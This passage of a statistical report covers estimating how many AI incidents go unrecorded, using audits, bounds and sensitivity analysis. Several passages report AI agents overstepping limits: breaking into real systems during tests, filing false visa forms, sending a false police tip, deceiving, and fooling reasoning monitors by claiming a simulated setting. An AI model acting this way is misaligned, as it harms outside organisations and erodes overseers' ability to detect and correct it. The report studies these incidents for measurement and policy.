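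A comparison is usable only if the database and the fuller record cover the same kind of event. Investigators could collect deaths in which a coroner had examined the person's chatbot conversations, and check how many were in AIID. Mengesha and colleagues think that incident reports will never measure the more private harms well, and that measuring those harms requires surveys and data from the companies.

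### How a validation sample identifies the reporting probability

A validation sample is a set of incidents that investigators find without using the database or the news stories behind it. They then look up each incident in the database. If they find $k$ incidents, $m$ of which are on record, and the database has $n$ records in total, the estimates are

$$\hat p = \frac{m}{k}, \qquad \hat N = \frac{n}{\hat p}.$$

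This is the two-list formula from capture-recapture. It works better here because the investigators sample at random, so they are as likely to select an obscure incident as a famous one.

Suppose an audit finds 50 incidents and 2 are in the database. The estimated reporting probability is 4%, so 1,500 records imply 37,500 incidents. But with only two matches, the 95% interval for the probability runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so the total could be from about 11,000 to 300,000. An audit ten times as large, with 20 matches among 500 incidents, would narrow the range to roughly 25,000 to 60,000. Even if none of the 50 incidents were in the database, the reporting probability would probably be below 6%, which would put the total above about 26,000, with no upper limit.

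The audit removes the ambiguity that defeated EM when it had only the count of reports. The count determines $\lambda p$, the expected number of reports, and the audit determines $p$. EM can use both if the M-step for the reporting probability becomes

$$p' = \frac{n+m}{N+k},$$

where $N$ is the current estimate of the total. The algorithm now heads for 4% and 37,500 from any reasonable starting guess, but very slowly. It is filling in 36,000 absent incidents with the help of only 50 audited ones, so near the solution each round leaves about 99.995% of the error. Halving the error takes some 13,000 rounds, and a program that stops when its estimates barely move could stop far from the answer. Simple division gets there at once.

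The calculation depends on three premises. The first is that the audit samples incidents at random. In the earlier example with 10,000 incidents, the newsworthy fifth each had a 0.5 chance of entering a list and the rest a 0.01 chance, so a list held 1,080 incidents. If newsworthy incidents made up half of the audit sample instead of a fifth, the estimated reporting probability would be 25.5% instead of 10.8%, and the estimated total would be about 4,200 incidents instead of 10,000.

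The investigators must also detect incidents reliably. If they tend to miss the same incidents that journalists miss, the database will look more complete than it is. Missing half of the incidents at random, however, would leave the expected share in the database unchanged. False alarms make the database look less complete than it is. If 10 of the 50 incidents were not really incidents, the correct estimate would be 2 out of 40, or 5%, and the total would be 30,000.

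The third premise is that incidents in the audit are matched correctly to those in the database. There are only two matches, so missing one would double the estimated total to 75,000, and adding a false one would reduce it to 25,000.

Even a perfect audit measures the reporting probability only for the population it samples. Knowing how often hospital software incidents in Ohio are reported is little help in estimating the rate for chatbot incidents in India, so correcting a whole database would require a separate audit for each important kind of incident.

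### AI companies' reviews of their own logs

The logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, are a promising source for such audits because they record what an agent did whether or not anyone outside the company noticed. Public databases rarely contain these logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that reporting to these databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive details such as an agent's reasoning. The paper recommends that companies keep activity logs for investigators.

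In 2026 some AI companies searched their logs for past incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity exercises in which its models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems, and disclosed them on 30 July. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, the company found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed.

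Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The result is reassuring about incidents that resemble the known ones, but finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as about 40%, and known incidents may be easier to find than unknown ones. Checking the 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag would require an enormous sample. If people read a random 10,000 of them and found nothing, the rest could still contain up to about 140,000 missed incidents. Random sampling is practical for measuring common, mild failures, but finding rare, severe ones requires a targeted search, and the detection rate of that search is unknown.

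Automated reviewers also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the incident that most concerned the company because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

A log review also can't find an incident if the agent erased the evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list, contains 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and engaged in some deception. No agent in the listed cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased its traces. Agents may not do this yet, but an incident whose traces were successfully erased would be unlikely to reach the list.

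Even when an incident has been detected, incomplete disclosure can make it difficult to link to a database entry. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as models submitting sensitive forms on real websites or getting around a restriction on data available for a fee. The company withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request. This is a reasonable way to protect vulnerable systems, but it means an analyst cannot be sure whether a database entry concerns the same event.

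Some of the details became public anyway. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model that was supposed to complete a practice form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect the tip until late September, so an August audit of July's incidents would have missed it.

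Companies also differ in which incidents they disclose voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour. Voluntarily disclosed incidents are therefore not a random sample even of the incidents companies know about.

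Disclosure can also contaminate the comparison, because news coverage of a company's announcement enters the database. AIM's entry for Anthropic's breaches, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a month after the company disclosed them. An analyst who searched for the three breaches that autumn would find them all and might conclude that AIM's coverage was excellent. She should use a copy of the database from before the announcement. She also has to decide how to count matches, since this entry covers three organisations. Another, the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), combines several breaches by OpenAI's agents.

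These reviews mainly cover testing, training and internal use. They could show how often incidents in those settings reach a public database, but not how often a customer's agent deletes the wrong files.

### User surveys and crash reports

Surveys can find harms that don't appear in a company's logs. Researchers would ask a random sample of people whether an AI system had harmed them, collect enough detail to identify each event, and look for it in the databases. If they found 100 victims of voice-cloning fraud and none of the cases were in the databases, the reporting probability for such fraud would probably be below 3%.

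The surveys that Mengesha and colleagues cite measure use rather than harm. In one from October 2025, 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another, 12% of teenagers used AI companions for emotional support. These figures help to estimate exposure, but they include no incidents to look up in a database. A survey about harm would also have gaps, because people who died can't answer and others could report only harms they recognised and were willing to describe.

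Crash rules come closest to meeting all three premises. Besides California's rule, a federal one has required specified companies since 2021 to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Such a crash must be reported if, for example, an airbag deploys, a vehicle is towed away, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is hit, or someone is killed or taken to hospital. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimated that autonomous vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

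These figures may count a crash twice if two companies report it, and the mileage for 2025 is an extrapolation. The cited rule is the April 2023 version, and any later change in what companies must report would alter the count. Still, an analyst could draw 200 of the 1,021 reports at random, remove duplicates and search AIID for each crash. This would take a few days and produce a defensible reporting probability for one kind of AI incident.

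### Reporting laws and their thresholds

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could eventually supply fuller records for other kinds of harm, but current laws apply to few systems or set a high threshold for reporting.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must report | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | No duty to publish |
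| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | No duty to publish |
| California, SB 53 | In force | "Critical safety incidents" at frontier developers | No duty to publish |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | No duty to publish |

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the postponement became law in July, so Article 73 will probably produce few reports before the end of 2027. Once it applies, companies will have 2 days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

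California's definition is narrower than its name suggests. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control only if they lead to death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York originally planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but then adopted California's definition.

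A prominent case in 2026 fell below California's reporting threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. California officials said OpenAI did not have to report the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy institute GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI recommends that reporting duties also cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

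American federal agencies have started to move in this direction. In October 2026, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and three agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. Hoefer explains that the practices cover significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Near misses are a separate category. Companies can share both kinds of report with the agencies, but researchers do not automatically get access to them.

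Some incidents will never reach the company New York's law regulates. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the law defines its scope by the resources used to train a model, and that these are a poor guide to the risks of agents. When anyone can download a model and run it privately, its developer cannot see what goes wrong. They also argue that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

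Even if every company complied, coverage of incidents below the reporting threshold would still be selective. Suppose that 1,000 severe and 9,000 mild incidents happen in a year, and a news-based database contains 20% of the severe ones and 5% of the mild ones. It then has 200 severe and 450 mild incidents, so 31% of its incidents are severe, compared with 10% of all incidents. A new law then makes companies report every severe incident, and the regulator publishes the reports. If the database adds the missing cases, it will contain 1,000 severe and 450 mild incidents. It will be more complete, but 69% of its incidents will be severe.

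Using the regulator's file as a validation sample for the whole database would also give the wrong total. The file would correctly show that the original database contained 20% of severe incidents. But dividing all 650 original records by 20% gives an estimate of 3,250 incidents, less than a third of the true 10,000, because mild incidents were much less likely to be reported. The file contains no mild incidents, so researchers could not use it to detect this difference.

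The method used for bank losses recorded only above a fixed sum would not fill this gap. It extends a curve of loss sizes below a numerical cut-off, and phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" do not provide one. A regulator could instead fill the gap by inspecting a random sample of cases below the threshold. If inspectors examined one in fifty of the complaints and alerts that companies had judged too minor to report, each incident they found would represent about fifty. The sample would still miss harms that had produced neither a complaint nor an alert.

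## Bounds and sensitivity analysis instead of a completed database

Few AI harms have fuller records like California's. For the rest, an analyst can work out the full range of answers that fit the records, or measure how far an answer moves when she changes an assumption. Both methods show how much of a result comes from the records and how much from her assumptions, though neither completes the database.

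### Worst-case bounds

Of the 600 invented chatbot records, 24 are severe, 216 are mild and 360 have no recorded severity. The severe share could be anywhere from 4% (24/600), if all the incidents with missing severity were mild, to 64% (384/600), if they were all severe.

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives such worst-case bounds from the law of total probability. Let $q$ be the severe share among records that give a severity, $m$ the share of records that don't, and $b$ the unknown severe share among those blanks. Then

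$$\text{severe share} = q(1-m) + bm.$$

Since $b$ must lie between 0 and 1, the severe share lies between $q(1-m)$ and $q(1-m)+m$. The width of this range is $m$, the share of records with a blank, which makes it 60 percentage points for chatbots. Only 10% of vehicle records have a blank, so the severe share of vehicle incidents must lie between 45% and 55%.

The same reasoning applies to absent incidents. If $s$ is the severe share among reported incidents and $\rho$ is the unreported fraction of all incidents, then

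$$s(1-\rho) \;\le\; \text{severe share of all incidents} \;\le\; s(1-\rho)+\rho.$$

With $s$ at 34% and $\rho$ at 90%, the range runs from 3.4% to 93.4%. Even if only half of all incidents are unreported, it runs from 17% to 67%. The analyst also has to know $\rho$, which no incident database contains.

The total number of incidents has a lower bound but no upper bound. With $n$ records, the total is $n/(1-\rho)$, which grows without limit as the unreported share $\rho$ approaches 1. Manski points out a similar problem with averages. If a quantity has no maximum, the average of its missing values could be arbitrarily large, so a single blank in a register of fraud losses removes the upper bound on the average loss.

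An upper bound on the number of incidents has to come from outside the database. For example, health authorities count all suicides, and the number in which a chatbot played a part can't exceed that total. A validation sample can also provide an upper bound. If the sample showed that at least 0.5% of incidents reach the database, 1,500 records would imply at most 300,000 incidents.

### Adding assumptions one at a time

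Assumptions narrow the range, but each one gives readers another reason to doubt the result. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Francesca Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption shrinks the bounds. For the chatbot records, such a report could look like this:

| Assumption | Severe share |
|---|---:|
| None | 4% to 64% |
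| Records of severe incidents are no more likely to include the severity than records of mild ones | 10% to 64% |
| The same, and at least one in five records of severe incidents includes the severity | 10% to 20% |
| Records of severe and mild incidents are equally likely to include the severity (MAR) | 10% |

The assumption that raises the lower bound to 10% is plausible if companies hide their worst incidents, but it could be wrong where police or hospital records make severe cases easier to rate. The "one in five" assumption narrows the range most, and an analyst would need evidence for it, such as a leaked company log. A reader who rejects an assumption can use the range above it.

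Assigning records to annotators at random can narrow the range of possible values for the share of incidents that are severe, though it can't determine the exact share. Suppose a diligent annotator fills in the severity for 200 of her 300 records and finds 20 severe incidents, while a hurried one fills in 40 of his 300 and finds 4. The worst-case bounds are 6.7% to 40% for her records and 1.3% to 88% for his. Because the records were assigned at random, the true severe share should be about the same in both sets, and so should lie where the ranges overlap, between 6.7% and 40%.

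Here the narrower range alone sets the combined bounds, but that isn't always so. Manski gives an example in which three clinicians' records limit the survival rate to 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. The overlap is 50–60%, and both of its endpoints come from the two wider ranges.

### Pattern-mixture models and the delta adjustment

Few people would believe that all 360 blanks are severe, or that none are. An analyst can instead state how she thinks the blank records differ from the others, and then vary the difference. A pattern-mixture model is built for this. It describes the two groups of records separately and mixes them in proportion to their size:

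$$P(Y) = P(Y \mid R=1)\,P(R=1) + P(Y \mid R=0)\,P(R=0).$$

Bayes' rule converts a selection model into pattern-mixture form and back. The pattern-mixture form has the advantage of isolating $P(Y \mid R=0)$, the distribution that the analyst has to choose because it can't be estimated from the records.

The simplest choice is the delta adjustment, which imputes the missing values under MAR and then shifts them by a stated amount, $\delta$. In *Nonignorable missing data*, Stef van Buuren chooses $\delta$ for a blood pressure example. He supposes that 65% of readings near 100 mmHg are recorded, rising to all of those near 200. The missing readings then average 13 mmHg lower than the recorded ones. He considers this scenario fairly extreme, so he treats −5 and −10 as the most likely values of $\delta$ and −20 as too extreme. Even the 13 mmHg difference moves the overall average by only 1.6 mmHg,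 because only about 12% of readings are missing.

For a yes-or-no field such as severity, $\delta$ is the difference in log-odds between the blank and filled-in records. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* describes this version for a survey with incomplete HIV results and recommends asking a subject-matter expert for the range of $\delta$. Among chatbot records with a known severity, the odds of a severe incident are 1 to 9.

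| Odds of "severe" in the blanks, relative to the filled-in records | $\delta$ | Severe share of the blanks | Severe share of all 600 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The same | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 18% | 15% |
| 5 times | 1.61 | 36% | 25% |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 53% | 36% |
| 30 times | 3.40 | 77% | 50% |

Every row fits the recorded data equally well, as with the earlier MAR and MNAR models. Sadinle and Reiter (2017), in *Sequential identification of nonignorable missing data mechanisms*, consider this an advantage when comparing models, because any difference between the results must then come from the untestable assumptions.

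Van Buuren warns against running extreme scenarios for their own sake, such as assuming that everyone who left a medical trial died. If nobody has a firm idea of which scenarios are reasonable, he prefers a careful imputation to a poor sensitivity analysis. This is good advice for blank fields, but analysts can't follow it for absent incidents, which have no record to impute from.

### Tipping points

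Sometimes it is easier to ask how large $\delta$ would have to be to overturn a finding, and then whether anyone would believe a value that large. Take the finding that vehicle records are more often severe than chatbot records. With vehicles at 50%, the two are level when

$$\frac{24 + 360b}{600} = 0.5, \qquad b = \frac{276}{360} \approx 77\%.$$

The finding therefore holds unless more than about 77% of the blank chatbot records are severe, compared with 10% of the filled-in ones. At that threshold, severity would be recorded for only 8% of severe chatbot incidents but 72% of mild ones, so companies would have to be very effective at hiding their worst cases. The blank vehicle records matter less. If all 40 were mild, the severe share of vehicle incidents would fall to 45% and the threshold to 68%.

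The same finding is much more fragile when it is extended to all incidents, recorded or absent. Suppose that 90% of vehicle incidents and 90% of chatbot incidents are absent, and that the recorded severe shares of 50% for vehicles and 10% for chatbots are correct. The order reverses if the severe share of absent chatbot incidents is more than about 4.4 percentage points above that of absent vehicle incidents. For example, if 5% of absent vehicle incidents and 10% of absent chatbot incidents were severe, the overall severe shares would be 9.5% for vehicles and 10% for chatbots. A low severe share among absent vehicle incidents is plausible, since minor bumps seldom make the news.

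### E-values and selective reporting

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, February 2026) proposes applying Manski's bounds and a measure called the E-value to AI incident data. Srivastava and Sah want to know whether more automated systems cause more harm, and they recognise that databases favour highly visible events. They don't write out the bounds, and they leave the empirical work to future studies. They suggest such a study would need more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and data on how many systems are in use.

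Suppose that highly automated and less automated systems are used equally and have 75 and 25 recorded incidents, a ratio of 3. If half of all incidents are unreported, another 100 are missing. The bounds on the true ratio are then 0.6, if all the missing incidents came from less automated systems, and 7, if they all came from highly automated ones. The bounds rule out a reversal, where less automated systems have more incidents, only if less than a third of all incidents are unreported. If more than half are unreported, no recorded ratio is large enough to rule out a reversal, because the missing incidents outnumber the recorded ones.

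The E-value addresses a different problem, confounding, in which a third factor creates a misleading association. Companies might, for instance, automate their riskiest tasks the most. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value as the minimum strength of association that an unmeasured confounder would need with both the suspected cause and the outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1,

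$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

A ratio of 3 gives $3 + \sqrt{6} \approx 5.4$. Risky tasks would have to be associated with both high automation and harm by risk ratios of at least 5.4 each, or more strongly with one to offset a weaker association with the other.

The E-value is a poor guide to selective reporting. For a recorded ratio of 3, the E-value is about 5.4, but the ratio falls to 1 if incidents involving highly automated systems are three times as likely as other incidents to reach the database. That is quite possible, since a system that acted on its own makes a better news story. Anyone who took 5.4 as the threshold would be too confident in the result.

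Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, developed a counterpart to the E-value for studies that observe only part of a population. They consider an unmeasured factor behind the selection, which for incidents might be newsworthiness. Four associations matter: the factor's link with the outcome and its link with selection, each measured in both of the groups under comparison. If all four are equally strong, the strength needed to explain away a result is

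$$\sqrt{RR} + \sqrt{RR - \sqrt{RR}}.$$

For a ratio of 3, this is about 2.9. The E-value's formula, which gives 5.4, applies again in special cases, such as when the selected people are at higher risk in both groups.

Smith and VanderWeele apply the method to a Brazilian study in which the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73 times higher after exposure to Zika virus in the womb. All four associations would have to reach 16.6 to explain that away, so they consider the evidence very strong. Differences between AI incidents are rarely so large. For the fivefold difference in severity between the vehicle and chatbot records, the threshold is 3.9, and newsworthiness could easily be that strongly associated with both severity and reporting.

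The method also works better for severity than for incident rates, because a database contains both severe and mild incidents but no uses of AI that went well. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to confounding, selection and misclassification together. Incident records are likely to have all three problems.

### Evidence tiers and abstention

Mengesha and colleagues grade the evidence for each estimate instead of correcting the database. Their framework has four tiers.

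1. An authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as federal crash reports do.
2. The analyst combines partial sources, as in the estimate of self-harm conversations.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The overall conclusion gets only as much confidence as its weakest input deserves.

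This scheme uses the count recorded in incident databases as a lower bound. The researchers give each estimate of harm a spread of possible values and remove any below that count. At present this seldom changes the estimates. Their estimate of harmful self-harm conversations in 2025 had a likely range of 2 to 8 million, whereas the AIID entries covered 110,025 at most. Duplicates and false allegations can also make the lower bound too high.

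The researchers abstained on several questions. They did reach a conclusion about autonomous vehicles, where they had crash reports, giving 91% of the weight to the view that use had grown while the rate of harm fell. They drew no conclusion about the trend in wrongful arrests caused by face recognition, because the available figures were four orders of magnitude apart. They found only a handful of documented cases a year, while seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches in total. Nobody had counted the searches by state and local police, who do most of this work.

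They also abstained on deepfake investment scams, despite having more data. American investment-fraud complaints rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, which would make the true numbers about 20 times higher. But the researchers did not know how many people the scammers had approached and so could not say whether each attempt was becoming more or less harmful.

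Publishing no estimate is better than publishing one that nobody can defend, but a fixed limit on the width of a range is somewhat arbitrary. If the reporting probability is between 1% and 50%, the upper bound on the total is 50 times the lower bound, which is within the limit. Whether that range is too wide depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

### Decisions under a wide range

Many statisticians have found worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. According to Manski, William Cochran helped propose a similar approach for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the resulting values were too large to be of use. Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls the bounds on a treatment's effect "often uninteresting" in practice, because they often include zero. An answer of "at least 1,500" would be of little use to a minister who asks how many AI incidents happened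 last year.

Manski replies that a decision-maker doesn't always need a single number. If one option is at least as good as another at every value in the range, and better at some, she can reject the other without knowing the true value.

Suppose the 600 chatbot incidents happened in one year, a severe incident costs society \$1 million, and a \$10 million safeguard would have prevented half of the severe ones. The 24 known severe incidents are enough to justify the safeguard, because preventing 12 of them saves \$12 million. Blank and absent incidents can only add to the savings, so the safeguard is justified anywhere in the range, even though the range has no upper limit. This conclusion assumes the records are true. If five of the 24 allegations were false, the known savings would fall to \$9.5 million and the decision would depend on the missing data.

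Suppose a regulator has one inspection team, which can prevent a tenth of the severe incidents in whichever sector it inspects. The records are consistent with 180 to 220 severe vehicle incidents and 24 to 384 severe chatbot incidents. Under MAR, the estimates are 200 and 60, so the team should inspect vehicles. Without MAR, either sector could have more severe incidents, so either choice could be better.

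Manski discusses two rules for such cases, and here they lead to different choices. Under the maximin rule, the team chooses the option with the better worst case, which is vehicles, where it would prevent at least 18 severe incidents, compared with 2.4 for chatbots. Under the minimax-regret rule, the team chooses the option with the smallest possible shortfall from the best choice, judged by each option's worst case. Inspecting vehicles could prevent up to 20.4 fewer incidents than inspecting chatbots, while inspecting chatbots could prevent up to 19.6 fewer than inspecting vehicles, so chatbots are narrowly the better choice under this rule. If the team can divide its time, it minimises the largest possible shortfall by spending 51% on chatbots and 49% on vehicles, which reduces that shortfall to about 10 incidents.

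These figures cover only recorded incidents. Once the regulator includes unrecorded ones, neither sector's total has an upper bound, so the possible shortfall is unlimited however the team divides its time. Minimax regret then gives no guidance until an audit or some other outside source bounds the totals.
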